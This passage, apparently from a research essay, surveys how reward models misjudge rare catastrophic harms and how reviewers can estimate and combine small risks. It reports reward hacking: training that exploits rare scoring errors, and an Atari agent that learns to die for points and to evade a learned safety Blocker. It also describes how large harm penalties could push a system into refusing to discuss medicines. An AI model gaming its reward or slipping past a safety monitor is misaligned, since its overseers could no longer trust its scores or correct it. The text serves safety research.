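The penalty for departing from the original model is about 60 times smaller for the more extreme strategy with the heavy tail, but 100 times larger with the bell curve. In the heavy-tailed case, the system's answers can be almost indistinguishable from the original model's nearly every time, and if true value has a light tail, they are no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic" because training produces a very high score without improving the answers; the term does not imply that anyone is harmed.

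Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and answers can be arbitrarily good. But they say independence seems not to hold in practice.

They give an example in which light tails are not enough. True values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of mediocre ones (those with true values between −1 and 1). The errors average zero, so the reward model is unbiased. But among answers that score above 6, fewer than one in a million has a true value above 6. The rest are mediocre answers whose scores were raised by error, and selecting for still higher scores never raises the average true value above 1.

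The heavy-tailed result shows only that such systems exist, so it is less alarming than it may sound. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, which might still lead to good answers. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence fixed. A system can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and there is little pressure on it to improve its other answers.

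### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and, for the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. The scores mostly followed a rough bell curve, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, and found only small gains from text that the chatbot would almost never write. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.

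This is fairly good evidence that these models don't have the problem in ordinary use. But 16,000 passages are too few to learn much about scores that occur once in a million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

The distribution of scores could also look harmless because the reward model underestimates how bad the worst answers are. If a deadly answer has a true value of −1,000 and the reward model gives it −3, the error is +997. If harms have a heavy tail and the scores don't, the errors must have a heavy tail too. Kwa and colleagues mention that scores could be light-tailed even when both the error and the true value are heavy-tailed, but consider this unusual. It seems less unusual for severe harms, since a limit of 2.9 on the learned gap would produce this pattern.

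### Tests since 2024

Later theoretical work also found that the tail of the error matters, but it complicates the rule. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separately proved that the tail determines whether pushing a measure too far is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption that errors are independent of true value. When error and true value both follow bell curves and true value varies more, true value keeps rising with the score, even though the two become less and less correlated. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low true value. There, selecting for high scores drove true value to its minimum and, surprisingly, did so faster when the error's tail was lighter. This is only one constructed example, but it shows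 that the weight of the tail isn't enough to predict the effect of selecting for high scores without knowing which answers have the large errors.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the idea by training a small language model. They made the reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the original sign. At the eighth power, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. With the usual KL penalty, the score kept rising during training, but the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose at first and then collapsed. A different penalty, which is stricter when a few answers become vastly more likely than before, largely prevented the collapse.

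The stronger model was only a substitute for human judgement, and Zhang and colleagues say that common reward models normally appear light-tailed. They altered the reward model by raising its scores to a power, which leaves every answer in the same order. The altered model therefore picked the same answer as the original in every pair, but training on it had very different results. A test that counts only how often a reward model picks the better answer could not have distinguished the two models.

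They also studied a system trained to exploit weaknesses in a reward model. Very high scores became more common than they would be under a bell curve, and the answers eventually got worse, as measured by another reward model. Heavy tails may therefore appear during training even if they were absent beforehand.

Gui and colleagues checked whether the answers that 13 real reward models scored highest were worse than others, without training a new system. They used five tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, with 32 answers they could mark right or wrong for each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and test, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. All six exceptions were in programming. With three of the models, picking the best-scoring of 32 programs gave results 8 to 17 percentage points worse than picking one at random. One of the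 three was a Starling model of the same size as the one whose scores had looked well behaved to Kwa and colleagues.

This is the most reassuring of the tests, because it used real reward models and found few failures. But picking the best of 32 answers is weak optimisation compared with training, and a test that marks answers only right or wrong scores a harmless bug the same as a deleted database. In simulations, Gui and colleagues also found that normally distributed errors can make selection worse than random if the errors are largest for bad answers. One simulated reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet its results got worse when it had more answers to choose from.

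If people and reward models are most often wrong about the worst answers, either because few examples exist or because the consequences are hard to foresee, their errors will be largest where true value is lowest. That would be worrying for severe harms, though nobody has yet shown that real reward models follow this pattern there. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt. This is sensible because a reward model could be reliable about recipes but unreliable about medicines.

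### Bad judgement and thin coverage

A reward model can be wrong about a disaster because people misjudged it or because they were never shown one like it. An early experiment with video games helps to separate these causes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an AI agent to learn three Atari games without ever causing a "catastrophe". The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

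One of the researchers watched the agent play for about four hours and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a second model, the Blocker, to copy these decisions and take over from the human. Blocking was easy for a person, who only had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and didn't need to be good at the game.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it reduced deaths from 5 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000. An earlier version did much worse in Road Runner, where the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. That version blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker apparently did not detect the danger because the scene looked unlike its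 training examples, and the death rate rose almost to what it would have been without supervision.

When the researchers rechecked the 20,000 frames of training data, they found mistakes in their own labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting these and retrained the Blocker, and deaths fell to a twentieth of the earlier rate. Label errors were evidently a large part of the problem, so thin coverage does not fully explain it. The errors were probably slips of attention or timing rather than misjudgements of severity, since the researchers knew what a catastrophe was and anyone watching would have recognised the danger.

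Coverage would still have been the harder problem to fix. Saunders and colleagues calculated the time a person needs for labelling as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Collecting examples of dangerous behaviour takes longer as an agent learns to avoid it. In Pong, a person took about 0.8 seconds to check each frame, and the agent at first tried to enter the forbidden zone about once every 166 frames, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

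Correct labels and enough examples may not suffice either. In another version of the Pong experiment, nobody blocked the agent after the first few hours, but each catastrophe lost it more points than it could ever gain by playing well. The agent never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. Further tests suggested that it kept forgetting how bad they were and had to relearn it. The penalty was correct and more than large enough, so the fault lay in the learning method.

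People can also know what would be bad, look at a relevant example and still give the wrong label because they misunderstand what the AI did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting raters' feedback in light of what they believed the AI was doing. If raters praise the robotic hand because they believe it is holding the ball, developers would treat the praise as approval of holding the ball. The proposal is attractive because it would let developers learn from raters' sound values even when their beliefs are mistaken. But it is theoretical, and it requires developers to know what the raters believed.

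These causes call for different remedies, and a simple test could help tell them apart. Researchers could collect the dangerous answers that a reward model scored too highly and show them to people with ample time and a full explanation of the consequences. If people score them correctly, the original problem was missing examples, careless mistakes or poor information. If they still underrate the danger, more labels of the same kind won't help.

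### Low stakes and high stakes

How much these errors matter depends on whether developers can correct them in time. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, developers can let a system make mistakes, collect ratings of what it did, and retrain it. They don't need to anticipate every dangerous case, because the system will learn from new cases it meets in use.

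Christiano expresses this as a limit on how much worse the system does in total than one that always acts as we would want. Leaving out a constant, the limit is

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

where *ρ* is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and *T* is the total number of decisions. If one decision can cost at most $10 and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions, the limit after a million decisions is $1 million, or $1 each. After 100 million decisions it is 10 cents each. But if a single decision can cost $1 billion, the limit after a million decisions is $100 trillion, which guarantees nothing.

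Christiano can prove such a limit only for simpler kinds of learning than neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them. The limit also requires a good way to score decisions. Retraining can fill gaps in coverage, but if raters share a bias, the system will learn the same mistake again. Christiano accepts that even if every decision is low-stakes, the world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

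The delay before retraining matters as much as the size of each mistake. A chatbot's bad advice about a medicine might do little damage in one conversation but a great deal if 100,000 people receive it before the developer notices. But holding an agent's file changes until the user has reviewed them makes some high-stakes decisions low-stakes.

A low average error is not enough for high-stakes decisions. Even if a reward model is right about 99.99% of dangerous answers, a system trained to find the highest-scoring answers may find the 0.01% that the reward model gets wrong. Christiano treats handling catastrophes as a separate problem and says that we don't yet know quite how to formulate it.

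### Written principles

Developers can write down principles and have an AI judge score answers against them, instead of asking people to compare answers. This helps with extreme outcomes because a principle can require a system to avoid deaths even if that means giving many rude answers, without anyone having to compare thousands of deadly answers with rude ones. A principle can also cover disasters that have never happened.

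The judge still has to apply the principle to a particular answer. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of ways to train AI with less human feedback, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe that AI judges' scores are still only proxies for what developers want. They warn that such feedback becomes more vulnerable to poor calibration, shared errors and exploitation when it depends less on independent evidence. Software can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or test a program by running it, but nobody can check a judgement about a catastrophe by letting it happen.

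A scale from 1 to 10 also limits the penalty for a deadly answer to nine points, however strongly the principle condemns it. People's own mistakes may have larger effects too, because someone who writes a bad principle affects the score of every answer the judge applies it to, while a rater who misjudges one answer adds only one bad label.

### Separate harm models

Another option is to train one model to score how useful an answer is and another to detect harm, so that a harmful answer can be rejected however useful it is. With a single score, usefulness can offset danger. For example, an answer that gains 4 points for being useful and loses 2.9 for being deadly scores 1.1, which beats a safe but unhelpful answer that scores 1.

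A veto can work even when harm scores don't reflect the size of the harm, at least for harms that are always unacceptable. The harm model only has to detect that an answer is unacceptable, whether it would kill one person or a thousand. Developers lose this advantage if they only limit the average harm score. A fault that adds 2.9 points to an answer's harm score and occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers raises the average by only 0.0003, which is far too little to exceed most limits.

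The Blocker, an early harm model with a veto, worked perfectly for simple catastrophes, but in Road Runner the agent found a case that the Blocker's training data did not cover. Saunders and colleagues first set it to block anything slightly suspicious, then relaxed it until the agent could learn the game. A chatbot developer would face the same choice between refusing harmless requests and letting some dangerous answers through. Keeping the harm model separate makes it easier to train it on extra examples of rare dangers without distorting the scores for usefulness.

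A veto is less useful when every option does serious harm, as with the hospital facing a cyberattack, because it may rule out all of them.

### Severity grades

For such decisions, the scores need to reflect how bad each harm is. Some developers already ask raters to grade how strongly they prefer an answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes three ways of using these grades and calls the choices behind them arbitrary. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the training formula, with a size picked by hand for each grade. HelpSteer2 gave comparisons a weight of 3, 2 or 1. If all raters give a pair the same grade, such a weight doesn't change the score gap that best fits their choices, because a weight of 3, for example, triples the count of mistaken labels along with the correct ones.

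The third method replaces each choice with a probability, for instance 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. These probabilities imply reward gaps of 2.9 and 0.6, so the strongest preference counts less than five times as much as the weakest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* recommends a statistical model that estimates the values of the grades from the data. This is less arbitrary, but the grades still describe how strongly someone prefers an answer, not how much harm it would do. A rater could choose "much better" when comparing a clear answer with a muddled one, or a safe dose with a fatal one.

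Developers could ask raters to grade severity directly and penalise a deadly answer, say, 1,000 times as heavily as a rude one. This would give deaths much more weight in training, but it would also make training far more sensitive to false alarms. If raters mistakenly graded 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as deadly, the average harmless answer would lose as many points as a rude one. A system trained on these grades might refuse to discuss medicines at all.

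The failure that Kwa and colleagues describe comes from extremely high scores, so large penalties need not cause it. Developers could limit how many points an answer can gain but not how many it can lose. Limiting both would remove the information that the grades were meant to add. In Kwa and colleagues' example, an AI that trades shares has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a moderately large one if its developers cap both profits and losses.

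Someone would still have to decide how many points to deduct for each grade. People who judge a million deaths to be only slightly worse than a thousand would set the highest penalties too close together, and the reward model would learn that mistake.

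## Asking the question differently

Changing a question is easier than changing the people who answer it. Asking differently lowered the public's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 2% to 1 in 30 million, so wording clearly matters. But a different answer is better only if it is closer to a known truth or fits better with the person's other answers. For example, someone who would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk and also $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of the same harm has probably ignored the numbers, even if nobody can say what removing either risk is worth.

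### Why small risks seem alike

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), separate groups given risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million offered the same insurance premium on average, although the first risk was 100 times the last. Offers were also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000, so this insensitivity to probability extends to larger risks.

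Each person saw only one of the risks. Most educated people would know that 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in 1 million if they saw both, but either number seems small on its own. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart, especially comparisons with risks of known probability, such as car accidents. People can then compare the plant's risk with a familiar one.

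This is good support for showing people reference events when they have to use an expert's probability. It is weaker support for the extinction survey, in which people had to estimate the probability themselves.

Some people don't think about probability when they make decisions. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment on risky business decisions in which only 22% of participants asked how likely the outcomes were. A form with a separate box for probability would at least remind people to consider it.

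### Seeing two cases together

The psychologist Christopher Hsee explains such results by "evaluability", meaning how easily people can judge a value on its own. In an experiment he published in 1996, people said what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the first and $27 for the second. A torn cover is easy to recognise as a defect without a comparison, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

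The number of lives saved can be as hard to evaluate as the number of entries in a dictionary. In another experiment in *High Stakes Decision Making*, one group valued airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives. Other groups valued equipment that would save only a percentage of the 150, and gave higher values for every percentage above 90%. Saving 98% of 150 people means saving 147, but 98% sounds nearly perfect, while 150 has no obvious standard of comparison. A reviewer might react more to a leak that exposes "95% of customers" than to one that exposes "4,000 customers", even if the second leak affects more people.

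Seeing cases together helps people rank them correctly, but they may still give the difference too little weight. Sunstein cites a 1995 study in which people would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to reduce it by 4 in 100,000. In a 1985 survey, more than 40% of people offered to pay the same amount even when the probability of death changed greatly.

Comparison can also draw attention to differences that hardly matter. A rater who sees a curt answer beside a polite one may mark the curt one down for a tone they would not have noticed otherwise. And if the rater records only which answer is worse, developers don't learn how much worse. It would be more useful for raters to compare a new case with two past cases whose outcomes are known, one mild and one severe, and judge where it falls between or beyond them.

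### Pictures of a risk

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested whether pictures make people more sensitive to probability. They mailed materials to people across the United States, then asked them by telephone whether they would pay various prices for a side-impact air bag. Some people read that the air bag would cut their yearly chance of dying in a car crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others read that it would fall from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000. The first reduction is twice as large, so it should be worth about twice as much.

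One group received no picture. Two groups received a "ladder" of risks, with either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and a fourth received a sheet of 25,000 dots. Preliminary results from 1,104 interviews appeared in EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999). The ranges here are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors:

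| Visual aid | Offer for the larger reduction ÷ offer for the smaller | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.75 to 1.62 |
| Linear ladder | 1.37 | 0.93 to 2.04 |
| Logarithmic ladder | 1.65 | 1.12 to 2.44 |
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 | 1.28 to 2.89 |

People responded to the size of the risk reduction with any of the three aids, but not without one. *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* reports that with the logarithmic ladder or the dots, offers were consistent with being proportional to the reduction.

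The preliminary figures imply that people who had no picture typically offered about $233 for the smaller reduction in risk and $257 for the larger one. Dividing each offer by the reduction in risk gives a value for preventing one death of $4.7 million in the first case and $2.6 million in the second. With the dots, people offered about $159 and $306, which gives values of $3.2 million and $3.1 million. The dots made people's answers much more consistent, but this doesn't show that $3 million is the right value.

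The experiment gives stronger evidence that a good picture helps than that dots work better than ladders, because the ranges overlap so much. The ladders also included reference events, such as a 2 in 10 million chance of dying from lightning, so the picture may not explain all of the benefit. A logarithmic ladder seems more practical for extreme risks, because showing a 1 in 1 million chance as a single coloured dot would take 40 of the sheets.

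Some aids don't help. In an earlier study, Hammitt and Graham compared a risk of 20 in 100,000 to 105 minutes in a year, but this did not make people more sensitive to the size of the risk. The analogy is accurate, but it replaces one small quantity with another that has nothing to do with danger.

### Ways of writing a probability

Earlier studies found that a "1 in 50" chance of a disease seems larger to people than a "20 in 1,000" chance, although both are 2%. LaCour, Serra and colleagues (2023) tested several wordings on 3,207 people and found that "1 in X" did not always make risks seem larger. When it does, the wording changes how people react without telling them anything new.

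The "1 in X" format also makes comparison harder, because a bigger X means a smaller risk. In a survey by Hammitt and Graham, 32% of people did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. Risks shown together should have the same denominator, for example 5 in 100,000 and 10 in 100,000.

"1 in X" has a clearer advantage when people write their own estimates, since "1 in 1 million" is easier to write than "0.0001%", but the format doesn't help them choose a number. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) proposed asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested letting people first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. People wouldn't need to know the risk of being struck by lightning,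 but the ranges offered could still influence their choice.

Broad verbal categories would make things worse. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasts of world events became less accurate when researchers reduced them to phrases or a few categories. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that precision helped most with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. If a form's lowest category is "below 1%", a reviewer cannot distinguish a 1 in 200 chance from a 1 in 1 million chance.

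The period over which a risk is stated matters too. *High Stakes Decision Making* cites research in which managers took an earthquake more seriously when they heard that it had a 1 in 4 chance of happening over 25 years instead of a 1 in 100 chance each year. (The exact figure is 22%, if the years are independent.) Similarly, if 1 in 10,000 commands is destructive, a developer who approves 200 a day without looking has a 2% chance of approving a destructive one each day, but a 99% chance over 250 working days. The yearly figure is better for deciding whether to read commands before approving them, though it would be misleading as a description of the risk from the next command.

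### Describing grades of severity

Each rater decides what a harm score of 7 out of 10 means, which may be why the raters in *DisaBench* agreed on rankings but not on scores. Describing each grade should reduce this kind of disagreement, because raters could match the case to a description. For instance, grade 3 could be "work that one person can redo in a day" and grade 4 "data that a business needs in order to operate".

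Descriptions cannot help a rater who doesn't foresee what an action will do. They also don't stop raters from giving the same grade to very large harms of different sizes when the scale has a fixed top grade. A scale with no top grade, on which each grade is ten times worse than the last, avoids the second problem.

Chemical engineers rate an accident's frequency and severity separately. AIChE's *Duck, Duck, Black Swan* quotes an industry glossary that defines severity as the "maximum credible consequences". This definition rightly focuses on bad cases, but engineers may disagree about which consequences are credible. A more definite question would be, "What size of loss do you think has only a 5% chance of being exceeded?"

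Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, tested questions of this type on 1,147 people, who forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, people gave the probability that the result would fall in each of several ranges. In the other, they gave the values they thought the result had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.26 when they gave probabilities and 0.58 when they gave values.

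The second format is therefore better for identifying good forecasters, but it doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. Some people also gave impossible answers, with values that went down as the percentages went up. A form could detect this and prompt them to try again.

### Testing questions on known risks

Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction, but official records show roughly how many people die from insect stings. Most people haven't seen that figure, so they have to estimate it much as they would an unknown risk. Researchers can word the question about sting deaths in several ways and see which wording produces the most accurate estimates.

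Ezra Karger demonstrated this in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in 1 million. Karger then told her the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She thought stings were probably more dangerous, so she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her error fell from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4.

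The exchange also shows why a question should specify the time period. A 1 in 50,000 chance over an 80-year life is about 1 in 4 million per year. Rodriguez's first answer would have been correct for a single year, and Karger had not made it entirely clear whether he meant a year or a lifetime.

One person's improvement could also be luck. The lightning figure may have informed Rodriguez or just pulled her answer towards it. To find out which, researchers could show one group true reference events that are all more common than sting deaths, and another group events that are all rarer. If both groups' estimates end up near 1 in 50,000, the events help people estimate. If the first group's estimates are much higher than the second's, people are mostly shifting their answers towards the figures they were shown.

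Pavel Atanasov, who studies forecasting, leads a larger project that compares ways of asking about unlikely events. Karger said in September 2024 that some ways had produced more accurate forecasts than others, but he did not say which was most accurate. Only a few hundred people had taken part, and he did not know whether the result would hold up. The project does not seem to have published fuller results since, so there is still little evidence on whether reference events make people's own estimates of tiny probabilities more accurate.

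Prediction markets offer another way to check forecasts of unlikely events. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) analysed more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Cheap contracts, which pay out if something unlikely happens, won far less often than buyers needed to break even. Traders may overestimate small chances, or some may enjoy betting on long shots.

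Rodriguez objected that unprecedented disasters differ from lightning in an important way, because we have no records of them. Someone might estimate deaths from stings well by remembering how often they hear of one, but that method is useless for estimating the risk of human extinction. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which Karger and Atanasov wrote with Philip Tetlock, concedes that a century of research shows how hard it is to transfer training from one subject to another.

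Karger replied that researchers can work up to such questions gradually. They might first ask about deaths from lightning this year, then about the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past records are still relevant to the second question, but technology could change the answer. If a wording has helped at each step so far, researchers have more reason to trust it at the next.

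This is a good reply about how people express small numbers. Someone who writes "2%" to mean "almost never" probably does so for both lightning and AI, and a better question could correct both answers. But it can't give people knowledge of how an AI system might cause a disaster, and even the tournament's most accurate short-term forecasters disagreed about that risk.

The objection matters less for ordinary accidents with AI agents. A company can run thousands of commands in disposable copies of its systems, record how often each kind of command does damage, and use the results to test its reviewers and forms.

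### Predicting other forecasters

When nobody will know the outcome for decades, researchers can score people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* calls its version "reciprocal scoring". Organisers choose forecasters with good records and divide them at random into two teams. Each team predicts the other's median estimate, for example of the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years, and the forecasters get their scores within days.

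The reasoning is that if the other team is thoughtful and you cannot communicate with it, your best guess about its answer is your best guess about the truth. This fails if the teams collude, or if everyone expects the others to write down an easy number such as 1%. Karger and his co-authors try to prevent this through their choice of forecasters and rules. They say that skill at predicting others correlates highly with accuracy on short-term questions, but recommend treating that skill as an imperfect substitute for accuracy.

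Reciprocal scoring can reduce noise, but it can't reveal a bias that everyone shares, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 but both teams believe it is 1 in 1 million. Each will predict the other's answer perfectly and get the best possible score, although both are wrong by a factor of 100. A forecaster who has worked out the true figure may be discouraged from reporting it, because they would get a better score by repeating the common mistake.

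### A form for approving an agent's action

Suppose a company asks reviewers to rate the risk of each action from 1 to 10 and then allow or deny it. A score of 6 could mean that a minor problem is likely or that there is a small chance of losing everything. A better form would separate these:

| Entry | Question | How to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Out of 1 million requests like this one, how many would do harm that the user did not intend? | Choose "fewer than 1", 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, then adjust the number |
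| Severity | If this one did harm and nobody could undo it, what would the loss probably be? What loss is there only a 5% chance of exceeding? | Two amounts, on a scale where each described grade is ten times worse than the last |
| Reversibility | Which copy would survive this action, and how long would it take to restore? | Name the copy, then choose minutes, hours, days, never or "don't know" |
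| Confidence | What have you checked? What is the highest probability you would consider reasonable? | List the checks, then give a number out of 1 million |

The probability question uses the same denominator throughout. Beside the scale, reviewers would see two kinds of past command with known failure rates, one common and one rare. Reviewers would give two amounts for severity because the typical loss may be trivial even when the worst losses are not.

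Reversibility has its own entry because it can change the decision even when the first two answers stay the same. *High Stakes Decision Making* includes both the size of the possible loss and the cost of reversing the decision in its definition of high stakes. This question might also have helped Grigorev most. He thought the command would remove only duplicates, so he would probably have entered a low probability and a small loss. To name a copy that would survive, he would have had to think about where the backups were. He might still have written "the automatic backups" without realising that the command would delete those too. The company should therefore require someone to verify the copy before any irreversible action.

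In the confidence entry, reviewers state what they have checked, because people often feel sure when they are wrong. Low confidence should never make a risk count for less. If a reviewer thinks the chance of harm is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1 million, the average is about 1 in 200, far higher than the 1 in 10,000 they might give as a compromise. A large gap between the reviewer's estimate and the highest reasonable figure should therefore prompt further checks.

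Filling in the form might take several minutes, so it would suit only the few actions that software has flagged as irreversible or potentially very harmful. Before adopting it, the company could give half its reviewers the old form and half the new one, and have them judge commands that the company has already run in disposable copies. It should count the dangerous commands each group approves and the harmless ones it refuses, and compare the probability estimates with the recorded failure rates. It should also show different reviewers different past commands as examples. If the estimates mostly follow the examples, the company should drop the examples. If the estimates are still no better than guesses, it should take the probabilities from its own records.

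## Combining several judges

If five reviewers fill in the same form for the same action, they will probably give five different answers. A company could average their answers, take a vote, or let any one reviewer stop the action. Each of these methods can remove some errors, but not those that all the reviewers share.

### What averaging can do

Suppose each of *n* reviewers makes errors with variance *v*, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *c*. The error in their average then has a variance of

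*v* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) / *n*)

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below *v* × *c*. As a share of one reviewer's variance, it comes to:

| Reviewers | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 24% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 20.8% | 50.5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reviewers only about halve the variance, and the first five achieve most of that reduction. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses this as an effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*), for *n* judges with correlation *c*. The hundred reviewers are equivalent to about two independent ones.

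Errors are correlated when reviewers have the same training or see the same incomplete information. The reviewers might all be too harsh on one command and too lenient on the next. They can also share a bias, which runs in the same direction every time. If reviewers score harm two points too low on average, with an error variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, one reviewer has a mean squared error of 6 and the average of a hundred has one of about 5.

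The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the 2022 forecasting tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That is a large gain, since the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat extending the current trend. The median also could not correct the forecasters' shared underestimate of AI progress.

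### Averaging very small probabilities

Suppose five reviewers put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1 billion. The company could take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds. For the last of these, it would convert each probability to odds, multiply the five together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability. The three methods give very different answers, and respond differently when one reviewer changes their mind:

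| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 450 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Lowest raised to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 450 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Highest raised to 1 in 10 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 39,000 |

If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the original estimates imply an expected loss of $2.2 million using their mean, $100,000 using their median and $16,000 using their geometric mean. Only the mean would justify a $500,000 safeguard.

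The right way to combine estimates depends on why the reviewers disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the arithmetic mean is correct when each estimate holds under a different set of circumstances, all equally likely, and nobody knows which applies. For example, one reviewer might assume that the backups are in a separate account, while another assumes that the command will delete them. The geometric mean is correct in other cases, such as when the reviewers are all repeating the same evidence, or when two reviewers have separate evidence but are overconfident by a particular amount.

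The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a broader case for the mean. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives each event a probability of about 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%, whereas the mean of the probabilities gives each event a third.

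A reader replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make tickets look well worth buying. Other readers reported that the median and the geometric mean had predicted better than the mean on Metaculus, a forecasting website. That is a good reason to prefer them for ordinary questions, but a method can do well on average on Metaculus and still be badly wrong about rare disasters.

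The mean seems the safest starting point for deciding whether to pay for a safeguard, because one very low estimate can't cancel a serious warning. But it also gives the most worried reviewer a lot of influence. In the example, the reviewer who said 1 in 100 accounts for 90% of the total, so the company should ask for that reviewer's reasons before it spends money.

Answers of zero need separate treatment. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from AI models, by convention sets the combined forecast to 0 if any forecast is 0 and none is 1. Some superforecasters in the tournament answered zero to questions about extinction. Under this convention, one person who wrote "0" to mean "very unlikely" would overrule everyone else.

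### Pushing a forecast towards 0 or 1

Forecasters sometimes move a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100% than the average, which they call extremising. They do this because separate pieces of evidence add up. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1, so together the evidence favours "no" by 9 to 1, and the combined forecast should be 10%.

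But if both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, their evidence would favour "yes", so the combined forecast should rise to 50% rather than fall towards 0.

Warnings about rare catastrophes are usually like the second case. Suppose 1 in 10,000 commands is destructive, and two reviewers who have checked different logs each estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular command is destructive. Each has found evidence that makes destruction about ten times more likely, so the combined chance is about 1 in 100. Multiplying the reviewers' odds without accounting for the 1 in 10,000 base rate would give about 1 in 1 million, which is 10,000 times too low.

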